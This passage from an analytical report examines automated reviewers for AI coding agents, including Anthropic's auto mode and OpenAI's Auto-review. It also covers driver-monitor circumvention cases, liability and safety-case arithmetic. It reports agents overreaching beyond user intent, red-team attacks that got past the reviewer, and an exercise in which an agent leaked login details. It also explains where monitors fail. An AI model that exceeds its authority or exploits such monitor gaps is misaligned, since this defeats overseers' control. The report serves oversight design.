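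The 17% is Anthropic's most realistic estimate of what the reviewer misses, but it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the results may be worse on new cases.

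In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change may not mean to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The red-team result is narrower. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks that got past the reviewer. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. The drop from 12% to 7% covers both these attacks and the ones Anthropic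 had worked from.

This is good evidence that the changes also helped against new attacks of the same kind. It doesn't show that the 17% has fallen to 7%, because the attacks were malicious, while the 52 cases involved agents going too far with an ordinary task.

In the flagged sessions, Anthropic found less harm with auto mode than with manual approval at every level of severity it examined. But users chose their own mode, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused. It also doesn't show how common serious harm is across all sessions.

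Ji and colleagues deliberately designed tasks that left it unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Their 81% also counts edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. The figure is therefore a poor estimate for everyday use, where many requests are clearer. Still, it fits Anthropic's own finding that the reviewer is weakest at judging what the user has agreed to.

### Automated review becomes the default

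In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans, and it later extended this to its other plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic staff said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

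Under the old default, users got a stream of prompts and had to change a setting to stop them. The new default gives them automated review unless they choose more supervision or none. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. An answer on the company's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, describes it as something that users set up and can turn off. It reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits, so the sandbox handles most actions first. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

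| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 requests. In a separate test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. It therefore rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but those requests weren't necessarily safe, since people approve dangerous ones too. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

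OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer receives some of the agent's messages and the output of its tools, as well as the user's messages. The added material should help the reviewer work out where a request came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text. Anthropic found that adding the same kinds of material made its own reviewer worse at catching overreach.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare how well Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review resist hidden hostile instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models in bypass mode, which runs without the reviewer, so nearly all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Crosley's *Claude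 Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher defeated auto mode in a small test that August.

The protections made a clearer difference for Codex, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when it ran with full access. Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, so the sandbox may account for part of that difference.

### Should a model replace the user's judgement?

The best argument for automated review is that it removes the main reason people switch off every check. A developer who wants to leave an agent running overnight no longer has to choose between bypass mode and finding it stuck at a prompt in the morning. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that auto mode was better than bypass mode and much faster than answering prompts. If many people agree, the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode should have fallen since June, when it was 25%. No newer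 figure seems to be public.

Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who was bypassing all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who was carefully reviewing every action. Auto mode caught about 83% of Anthropic's 52 cases of real overreach, so a user would have to be very careful to do better. People stopped at most about 76% of bad requests in the experiments on human approval, though those requests differed too much from Anthropic's cases for a direct comparison.

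The main argument against automated review is that the reviewer may miss the same problems the agent misses. Claude Code's reviewer is usually another Claude model, and Codex's is another Codex agent. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over from human code reviewers, but accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw that models in its family tend to write. It proposes using several reviewers, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them to agree. That would probably catch more flaws, but would also cost more and produce more false alarms.

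Wang and colleagues make the related objection that if hostile text can manipulate an agent, similar text might manipulate the model guarding it. Anthropic withholds files and web pages from its reviewer, which addresses this problem directly but not completely. Wang and colleagues also argue that no model can know what the user never said, such as which database matters. Anthropic's analysis of its reviewer's misses supports this.

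Part of their case is now out of date. Their survey to April 2026 found no product in which a model checked actions against the user's intent, and they took this as evidence that people were indispensable. Claude Code and Codex now both use a model for this check.

A person isn't automatically an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 planted commands that the reviewer missed. But the project wasn't theirs, so they had no knowledge of their own to add. A developer may know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that a database is live, and this seems the best reason to keep a person involved.

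Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed do. A Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

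Switching modes by hand works only if the user remembers. An ask rule is more dependable because it forces a prompt for the chosen commands even in auto mode. If a user sets such rules for only a few serious actions, each prompt will also stand out more.

### Limits that users can't overrule

Users can switch off most of the designs described so far. They can't switch off limits set by an administrator, so these are the only one of the five designs that should hold against a user determined to get round them. In Claude Code, administrators can disable auto mode for everyone in an organisation. In Codex, a company's policy for the automated reviewer takes precedence over the user's own. If the reviewer refuses an action, the user can ask for that exact action once more, but OpenAI says the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to overrule it.

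Anthropic argues that such limits are needed most where users can't judge what they are approving. An office worker shouldn't have to interpret a shell command, so Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. The machine contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside it, so a careless approval can't release them.

Limits of this kind can also protect deceived users. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious request. The agent sent out login details in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic's model-based defences rely on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. A limit on which files the agent can read, or where it can send data, would still have worked.

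Strict limits have drawbacks. The virtual machine that contains Cowork also keeps out the security software that many companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can't foresee every legitimate task, so people will sometimes need an exception and have to wait for it. If exceptions take too long, some may move the work to a personal computer or another product, where the limits don't apply. Trębacz and colleagues' account of how users respond to friction makes this plausible, but there seem to be no figures on how often it happens.

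### Undoing actions and showing their effects

Approval matters less when the user can undo a mistake. A system can keep a copy of the original files, let an agent make changes freely, and ask the user about the result later. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent a summary of what each command changed, so the agent can reverse its own mistakes.

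*Shall We Approve?* tested YoloFS on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly destroyed a file. The harm remained in 35.3% of tasks with YoloFS, compared with 71.6% with no safeguard. But in a second set of tasks, which included leaked passwords, YoloFS did no better than no safeguard (21.2% against 19.7%), because it can't undo a leak once the password has left the machine.

This suggests requiring a person's approval for actions that can't be undone and letting most others run. Claude Code's auto mode does this in part. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether the project contains any and tells the reviewer.

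*Shall We Approve?* introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and holds back the result. It then gives an approver a short report of what the command changed, which protected files it read and where it tried to connect. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. The report helps because the same command can do different things in different projects. A standard clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on how each project defines it.

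The researchers paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that used the same request and command. The table shows how the same approver performed when given different information.

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

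Predicting a command's effects reduced harm as much as observing them did, but only observation let the approver recognise the harmless commands. This matters for circumvention because few users would tolerate a check that blocks most of their legitimate work. The report took little time to produce, and a typical decision took 3.2 seconds with it and 3.3 seconds without it.

When the researchers replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code, harm on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so this tests the design more than Anthropic's actual product. The approver was also a model in every version. Caper's reports might help people too, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt stated the consequence, but nobody appears to have tested this.

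Trial runs are limited because a program may behave differently the second time, or on a machine with network access. Trial runs also can't safely test actions meant to change something outside the sandbox, such as sending an email or updating a live service. For those actions, the approver still has to judge the request itself.

### Testing attention with planted prompts

Where people still approve actions, an organisation can measure how well they do it by planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

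An employer could show each developer one planted prompt a month. With 200 developers, the sampling error on the monthly catch rate would be at most about seven percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to detect small changes, but it would easily distinguish a team that stops most dangerous commands from one that stops one in seven. The catch rate would also reveal rubber-stamping, which an approval rate does not.

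The tests could improve attention as well as measure it. People tend to miss fewer problems when problems are more common, and a developer who knows that some prompts are tests has a reason to read the prompts. So the measured catch rate might be higher than it would be without the tests. Developers could also learn what the test commands look like and catch those while missing real problems, so the employer would need to vary the test commands.

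Planted prompts can't measure the supervision of actions that never produce a prompt. A developer with a broad allow rule or bypass mode would see few tests or none, and so, increasingly, would anyone using auto mode. In auto mode sessions, an organisation would have to plant its dangerous commands in front of the automated reviewer, which would measure the reviewer's catch rate, not the user's attention.

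## Who is responsible when a check is defeated?

When someone defeats a check and another person gets hurt, blame could fall on the user who broke the rule, on the company whose check was easy to defeat, or on an employer who made the rule hard to follow. Courts and investigators often divide the blame. The best-documented decisions concern cars, and there seems to be no judgment yet on a developer who bypassed a coding agent's prompts.

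### The user

Drivers who defeat a check usually know they are supposed to supervise, and they are often the last people able to prevent a crash. Holding them responsible should also deter others. A developer who skips a prompt bears only part of the loss if other people's data leaks, and liability would make the developer bear more of it.

In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a drunk driver's conviction as guidance for lower courts. The man had used a device to get round his car's hands-on check, and he still counted as the driver although the automation was steering. In the first US trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

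In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The idea depends on how much control the person really had. It fits a driver whose car hands back control a second before impact, but not one who hangs a weight on the steering wheel and naps, because that driver gave up control they could have kept. A doctor with 1.2 seconds per insurance claim is in between, since they could refuse to sign but couldn't review the files at that pace.

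### The maker and foreseeable misuse

A maker can be responsible for misuse it should have expected. The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. On this view, a warning in the manual doesn't necessarily clear the maker of blame, because the maker knows many people will ignore it.

The maker is also better placed to fix the problem. It may have records of the misuse, and it can change the software in every car, while each driver can change only their own behaviour. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, so a maker can foresee that drivers may stop watching.

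Almost any misuse looks foreseeable once it has happened, so Florida law requires more than foreseeability, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains. Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a product is defective. Under one, a product is defective if it was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when used as intended or in another way its maker could reasonably foresee. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge the design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made.

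### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), he understood that watching the road was his job and that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45 mph limit for such roads. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

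But the order also describes a check that had failed to change his behaviour. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He frequently pulled over, reset the system and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it on a two-lane rural road.

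Resetting a lockout is circumvention if the driver then goes on as inattentively as before. The immediate cause of the crash was a dropped phone, but a lockout that McGee couldn't reset might have kept Autopilot off that day. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought the stricter suspension Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash. The easily reset lockout was one of three alleged design defects, according to the legal publisher Quimbee. It is probably the hardest of the three to excuse as beyond the technology of 2019, since a longer lockout needs no new sensor.

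Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom did not accept that his admission of unsafe driving settled the matter, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). McGee had settled a separate suit and wasn't a defendant at the trial.

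Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. More than four-fifths of the total was punitive, so the size of the verdict is a poor guide to how the jury divided the blame. According to WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, the argument for punishing Tesla rested on its public statements and marketing.

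Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla:

- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver mainly responsible.
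- Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that limits on where automation works, camera monitoring of drivers and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom.

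Few cars had these features, as the Chamber says, but General Motors had sold a car with the first two since 2017. That same year, the NTSB urged Tesla and five other makers to limit where their systems work and to detect inattention better. Under Florida law, what was technically known also matters, not only what was customary. The Chamber has a stronger argument on causation, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and might have reached for his phone in any car.

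The appeal court could also reduce or remove the punitive damages and leave the division of responsibility alone.

### Ford's BlueCruise

The NTSB's statements of probable cause primarily blamed the drivers in both BlueCruise crashes. In San Antonio, the NTSB cited distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia, it cited alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction caused by overreliance and misuse. It listed Ford's system only as a contributing factor, because the system couldn't detect the stopped car in San Antonio and let the driver in Philadelphia go 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Neither statement mentions the weaknesses of Ford's driver monitor.

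But those weaknesses feature heavily in the NTSB's findings and recommendations. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in line with it, and warn drivers soon enough to prevent long glances away. It asks Ford to make the same changes, but only in new vehicles. It also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for manufacturers on reducing complacency and misuse.

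The two parts of the report answer different questions, because a drunk driver can be the main cause of a crash even when a better monitor is the most practical way to prevent the next one. Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in April 2026 (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). Convicting her would not change the monitors in other cars.

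Ford responded that no quality defects or equipment failures had been found in BlueCruise, Collision Repair Mag reported. Even if so, a monitor can work as designed and still count a 0.2-second glance as attention. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA has enforcement powers, and its investigation of the crashes was still open around the same time, according to ArcaMax.

The NTSB also found large differences in what carmakers know. Ford learned of one crash from a message board and of the other from the NTSB's inquiry. Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, accounted for 2,439 incidents in NHTSA's database, about 85% of the total. Records of misuse become evidence against the maker, as Tesla's records of McGee's lockouts did, and a maker that keeps few records can more easily say it didn't know. The NTSB's proposals would reduce that advantage by requiring every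 new car with partial automation to record driver alerts and notify the maker of serious crashes. NHTSA had planned to consider adding automation data to crash recorders but dropped the plan in 2025.

### The employer

An employer decides how much work people have and whether anyone looks at how they do it. It can also see patterns across many workers that no one worker could.

A good test of the employer's responsibility is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber paid a safety driver to watch the road, but the driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely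 reviewed the cabin videos that could have revealed phone use. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since only the driver received a criminal penalty. But the comparison isn't exact, because the driver could have put the phone down. Uber's decisions made distraction more likely and harder to detect, but they didn't make it unavoidable.

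An employer has a weaker excuse when the workload makes supervision impossible. The patients who sued over Cigna's bulk refusals sued the company, not the doctors who signed them. The same reasoning could apply to a software company that sets output targets its developers can't meet if they read the prompts, especially if it tolerates bypass mode. Respondents estimated that tampering in German factories was more common where managers tolerated it.

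The employer's best defence is that it gave people enough time, set limits and checked that the limits worked, but somebody evaded them anyway. An employer that never checked can't convincingly make this defence. With coding agents, checking can be as simple as looking at the settings.

### Sellers of cheating devices

A regulator can also act against whoever supplies the means of defeating a check. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of the Autopilot Buddy to stop and gave the company ten days to certify that it had ended US marketing, sales and distribution. The agency claimed authority over the device because it regulates motor vehicle equipment, which includes add-on devices for cars. The order applied to one seller and did not require anything of drivers who already had the device.

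Another federal law forbids businesses such as dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment, but it covers only equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. No such standard requires cars with partial automation to monitor the driver. NHTSA could treat the weight as dangerous equipment even though US law didn't require the check that the weight defeated.

### What the rules require of a check

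Since 7 July 2026, every new car sold in the EU has had to include a distraction warning that tracks the driver's gaze. New models have had to include one since 2024. The table lists the warning's time limits, as reported in Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*, with the main features of other rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it address circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
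| EU distraction warning | A warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down at more than 50 km/h, or 6 seconds at 20–50 km/h | Barely. It requires a warning, not a lockout |
| UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 | Monitoring of the driver's engagement when partial automation is on, with escalating warnings | Yes, in general terms. Makers must guard against foreseeable misuse |
| China's draft standard, September 2025 | Monitoring of both hands and gaze | Partly. A device that fakes only one signal shouldn't be enough |
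| US federal rules | No monitor for partial automation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system that people can oversee effectively | Partly. Oversight must address risks from foreseeable misuse |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Only indirectly, through the support they receive |

The EU warning mostly ensures that a check exists. It focuses on the lower part of the cabin, so a driver who looks down at a phone in their lap should get a warning, but one who holds the phone in line with the road may not. UN Regulation 171 comes closer to requiring a check that is hard to defeat, but its general duty to guard against misuse is much vaguer than a requirement to test the system with a weight on the wheel or a fake face in front of the camera.

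Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act divide responsibility between makers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 14 requires makers to design for human oversight and to account for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations to assign suitable people and give them the necessary support. An overseer with no time to read a case arguably lacks that support, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

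The articles apply only to uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. They leave most car safety to vehicle law and generally don't cover ordinary programming with a coding agent. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether the duties apply yet depends on the outcome of that proposal.

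### When the maker loosens the check

Sometimes the maker weakens a check before any user tries to defeat it. In July 2023, NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain a software update that let some drivers use Autopilot for long periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. Krisher, in *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods*, reports that the agency feared more drivers would try to activate the feature now that the public knew about it. Tesla faced a penalty of more than $131 million if it failed to answer.

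Tesla didn't give Krisher a reason. Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports, suggested that Tesla might have started using its cabin cameras to monitor drivers instead. If so, the change could have made the check stronger. A longer interval between prompts is therefore weak evidence of a looser check unless we know how else the car monitors the driver.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had offered a more general reason two days before the Key Largo crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he argued that driver monitoring makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a human, but doesn't help much once the system is dramatically better. That is reasonable in principle, since a check on a nearly perfect system would mostly interrupt people for nothing. But the maker would have to show that its system had reached that level, and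 McGee's car couldn't be relied on to stop at a stop sign.

In December 2025, Musk wrote that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. He argued for relaxing the phone warnings because strict monitoring leads people to switch the system off, text while driving manually, and switch it on again. This is the best reason for relaxing them, and it resembles the case for replacing a coding agent's approval prompts with an automated reviewer. To test it, Tesla would need to show how many drivers do this and whether crashes fall when the warnings are relaxed.

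Almost every US state bans texting while driving, so a driver could be fined for texting even if the car allowed it. If that driver crashed, the maker could cite its instruction to stay attentive, while the driver could say the monitor gave no warning. A maker that deliberately permits a distraction has a hard time arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable.

### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

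Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt faulty algorithms and let front-line workers take the blame when something goes wrong.

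Cigna's case shows how this could happen outside government. If ProPublica's account is right, state rules requiring a doctor's review made the refusals look medically supervised without ensuring any real supervision. Without those rules, patients might at least have known that software was making the decision.

A weak check is better than none if everything else stays the same. Even Anthropic's testers stopped some of the planted commands, which could have done damage in real use. But if a regulator permits a system only because it has a check, the few errors that people catch may not make up for the many they miss.

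Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. This would delay some useful systems, and a small agency might struggle to run the studies, but the evidence can be simple. An agency could have its reviewers check a few hundred past cases with known errors, at the pace the job would require, and count how many errors they catch.

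## What does a circumvention rate do to a safety case?

Testing reviewers in this way would show an agency how many errors they catch when they do the job, but the agency would also need to know how often they skip the review. Any safety case that relies on human oversight depends on both figures, and even a modest circumvention rate sharply limits the protection that oversight can provide.

### Where human oversight enters a safety case

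*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. In the paper's sketch of a safety case for an advanced model, an AI assistant monitors for misuse and flags suspected violations to a staff member.

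*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats people as part of the system. Its example is the many copies of GPT-4 that OpenAI runs, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs. Before assessing how the AI itself might cause harm, a developer has to justify its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that companies allowed to retrain a model will follow the terms of service. The assumption that users read approval prompts is of the same kind.

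A developer could misuse the scope to avoid the problem. The claim "This car is safe with an attentive driver" stays true however few drivers are attentive, because crashes with inattentive drivers fall outside the stated conditions. Buhl and colleagues guard against this by requiring the objectives to concern outcomes, so the developer has to show that the car is safe enough with the drivers it will actually have.

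Those drivers also change. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision to release a model, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from early development until they retire the system. People usually learn to get round a check after release, so a safety case that isn't updated after release would miss most of their workarounds.

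### How process plants count operators and bypasses

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have long estimated the chance that a safeguard that depends on people will fail when needed. They call this the safeguard's probability of failure on demand. Its inverse is the risk reduction factor, which is the expected harm without the safeguard divided by the expected harm with it.

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that engineers typically assume an operator has a one in ten chance of failing to act correctly, even in a well-designed system. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company can claim that an alarm relying on an operator reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, as a "low integrity" safeguard. To claim more, the company must meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the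 sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. Many organisations hesitate to count an operator's response at all, according to *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026), although an operator can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

A failure rate of one in ten means a catch rate of 90%. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands, a risk reduction factor of about 1.16. A safety case for a coding agent shouldn't use the one-in-ten assumption, because an alarm at an industrial plant means that something is probably wrong, while a permission prompt usually doesn't. That difference also makes the comparison a little unfair to the testers.

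Plants also have rules for a safeguard that somebody has switched off. Engineers call this a bypass and do it openly to repair or test equipment. The first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems (IEC, 2003), told designers to minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running, protect bypass switches with keys or passwords, and make sure the operator knows when any part of the system is bypassed.

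The current edition also requires companies to define the longest time a system may stay in bypass. Ed Marszal, head of the consultancy Kenexis, explains on its podcast that the limit should come from the safety calculation. If engineers assumed that repairs take at most 72 hours (long enough for a Friday-evening failure to wait until Monday), a longer bypass breaks the assumption behind the result. Time spent on testing counts too, because the safeguard can't work during the test.

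In *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed*, Bridges (2022) adds the fraction of the year a safeguard spends bypassed to its rated chance of failure. He sets the maximum bypass time at the point where the total reaches about three times the rated chance.

| Rated chance of failure | Longest bypass per year | Risk reduction as rated | Risk reduction at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
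| 0.1 | 73 days | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 7.3 days | 100 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 0.73 days | 1,000 | 330 |

The better the safeguard, the less bypass it can tolerate. Bridges's limits are generous. He lets a safeguard lose two-thirds of its protection and keep its rating, because the ratings are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Unlike circumvention, an authorised bypass is also something people know about. According to Schneider Electric's *Triconex Safety View*, IEC 61511 lets a plant keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis finds that other measures reduce the risk enough. Marszal says the substitute is generally a person with written instructions, unless a second device does the same job, and that engineers must ask whether the person could realistically act in time.

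In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) count known downtime separately from hidden failures because they assume that people take extra precautions when they know a safeguard is off. When a driver secretly hangs a weight on the steering wheel, nobody takes extra precautions, so a safety case should count this as a hidden failure.

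Process plants are an imperfect model for handling human behaviour. *SIL 3 SIL 2 and Unicorns* (2019) criticises the standards for leaving specific human errors out of the calculation that verifies a system's reliability. Slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) note that IEC 61511 mentions human factors but gives little or no guidance on including them in a risk analysis.

### The ceiling on risk reduction

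The same reasoning gives a formula for any human-in-the-loop check. Take all the harm that an AI system's actions would cause if there were no check. Let *c* be the share of that harm that would occur while someone has circumvented the check, and let *d* be the check's catch rate the rest of the time.

The check has no chance to stop the share *c*. Of the remaining 1 − *c*, it misses 1 − *d*. The harm that remains is therefore

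*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) = 1 − (1 − *c*)*d*

and the risk reduction factor is

1 / [1 − (1 − *c*)*d*]

A perfect check (*d* = 1) still leaves a fraction *c* of the harm, so it reduces harm by a factor of 1/*c*. If a tenth of the harm occurs while the check is off, no improvement to the check can reduce harm more than tenfold.

Hardware failures limit reliability in the same way. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the equipment behind a typical alarm contributes 0.045 to the alarm's chance of failure, or 0.024 with safety-rated parts, so even a perfect operator couldn't bring the total down to 0.01.

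The table gives the risk reduction factor for several combinations. The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the 89% is the catch rate of its automated reviewer, and the 25% is the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode.

| Harm that arrives while the check is off (*c*) | *d* = 13.6% | *d* = 89% | *d* = 95% | *d* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.16 | 9.1 | 20 | No limit |
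| 1% | 1.16 | 8.4 | 17 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.15 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 20 |
| 25% | 1.11 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.07 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Claude Code. A quarter of sessions may not necessarily account for a quarter of the harm, and Anthropic measured both catch rates on planted commands.

Ending all circumvention makes little difference when the check is poor. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would raise the factor from 1.11 to 1.16, while at 89% it would triple the factor, from 3.0 to 9.1. A company whose users approve almost everything should therefore improve the check before it addresses bypass mode. A company with a good check may gain more by keeping people from turning it off.

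A developer with a catch rate of 95% can claim a tenfold reduction only if the circumvention rate, *c*, is below about 5%. If the catch rate is 89%, the claim fails even if nobody circumvents the check.

The formula assumes that the check doesn't change how much harm people and agents attempt, which may be optimistic. A driver who trusts the monitor to warn them in time may look away more, in which case the true reduction is smaller.

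It also assumes that nothing else protects people while the check is off. Plants take extra precautions during a bypass, and a company could do the same by forcing every session without prompts into a sandbox. If the sandbox prevents 80% of the harm, then with *c* at 25% and *d* at 89%, the circumvented sessions contribute 5% of the original harm instead of 25%, and the overall factor rises from 3.0 to 7.5.

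### Why the rate must count harm

Bridges's method treats the share of the year spent in bypass as the chance that the safeguard is missing when needed. That works if trouble is equally likely on any day. But people don't circumvent checks at random, so the share of users or sessions involving circumvention can be a poor substitute for the share of harm.

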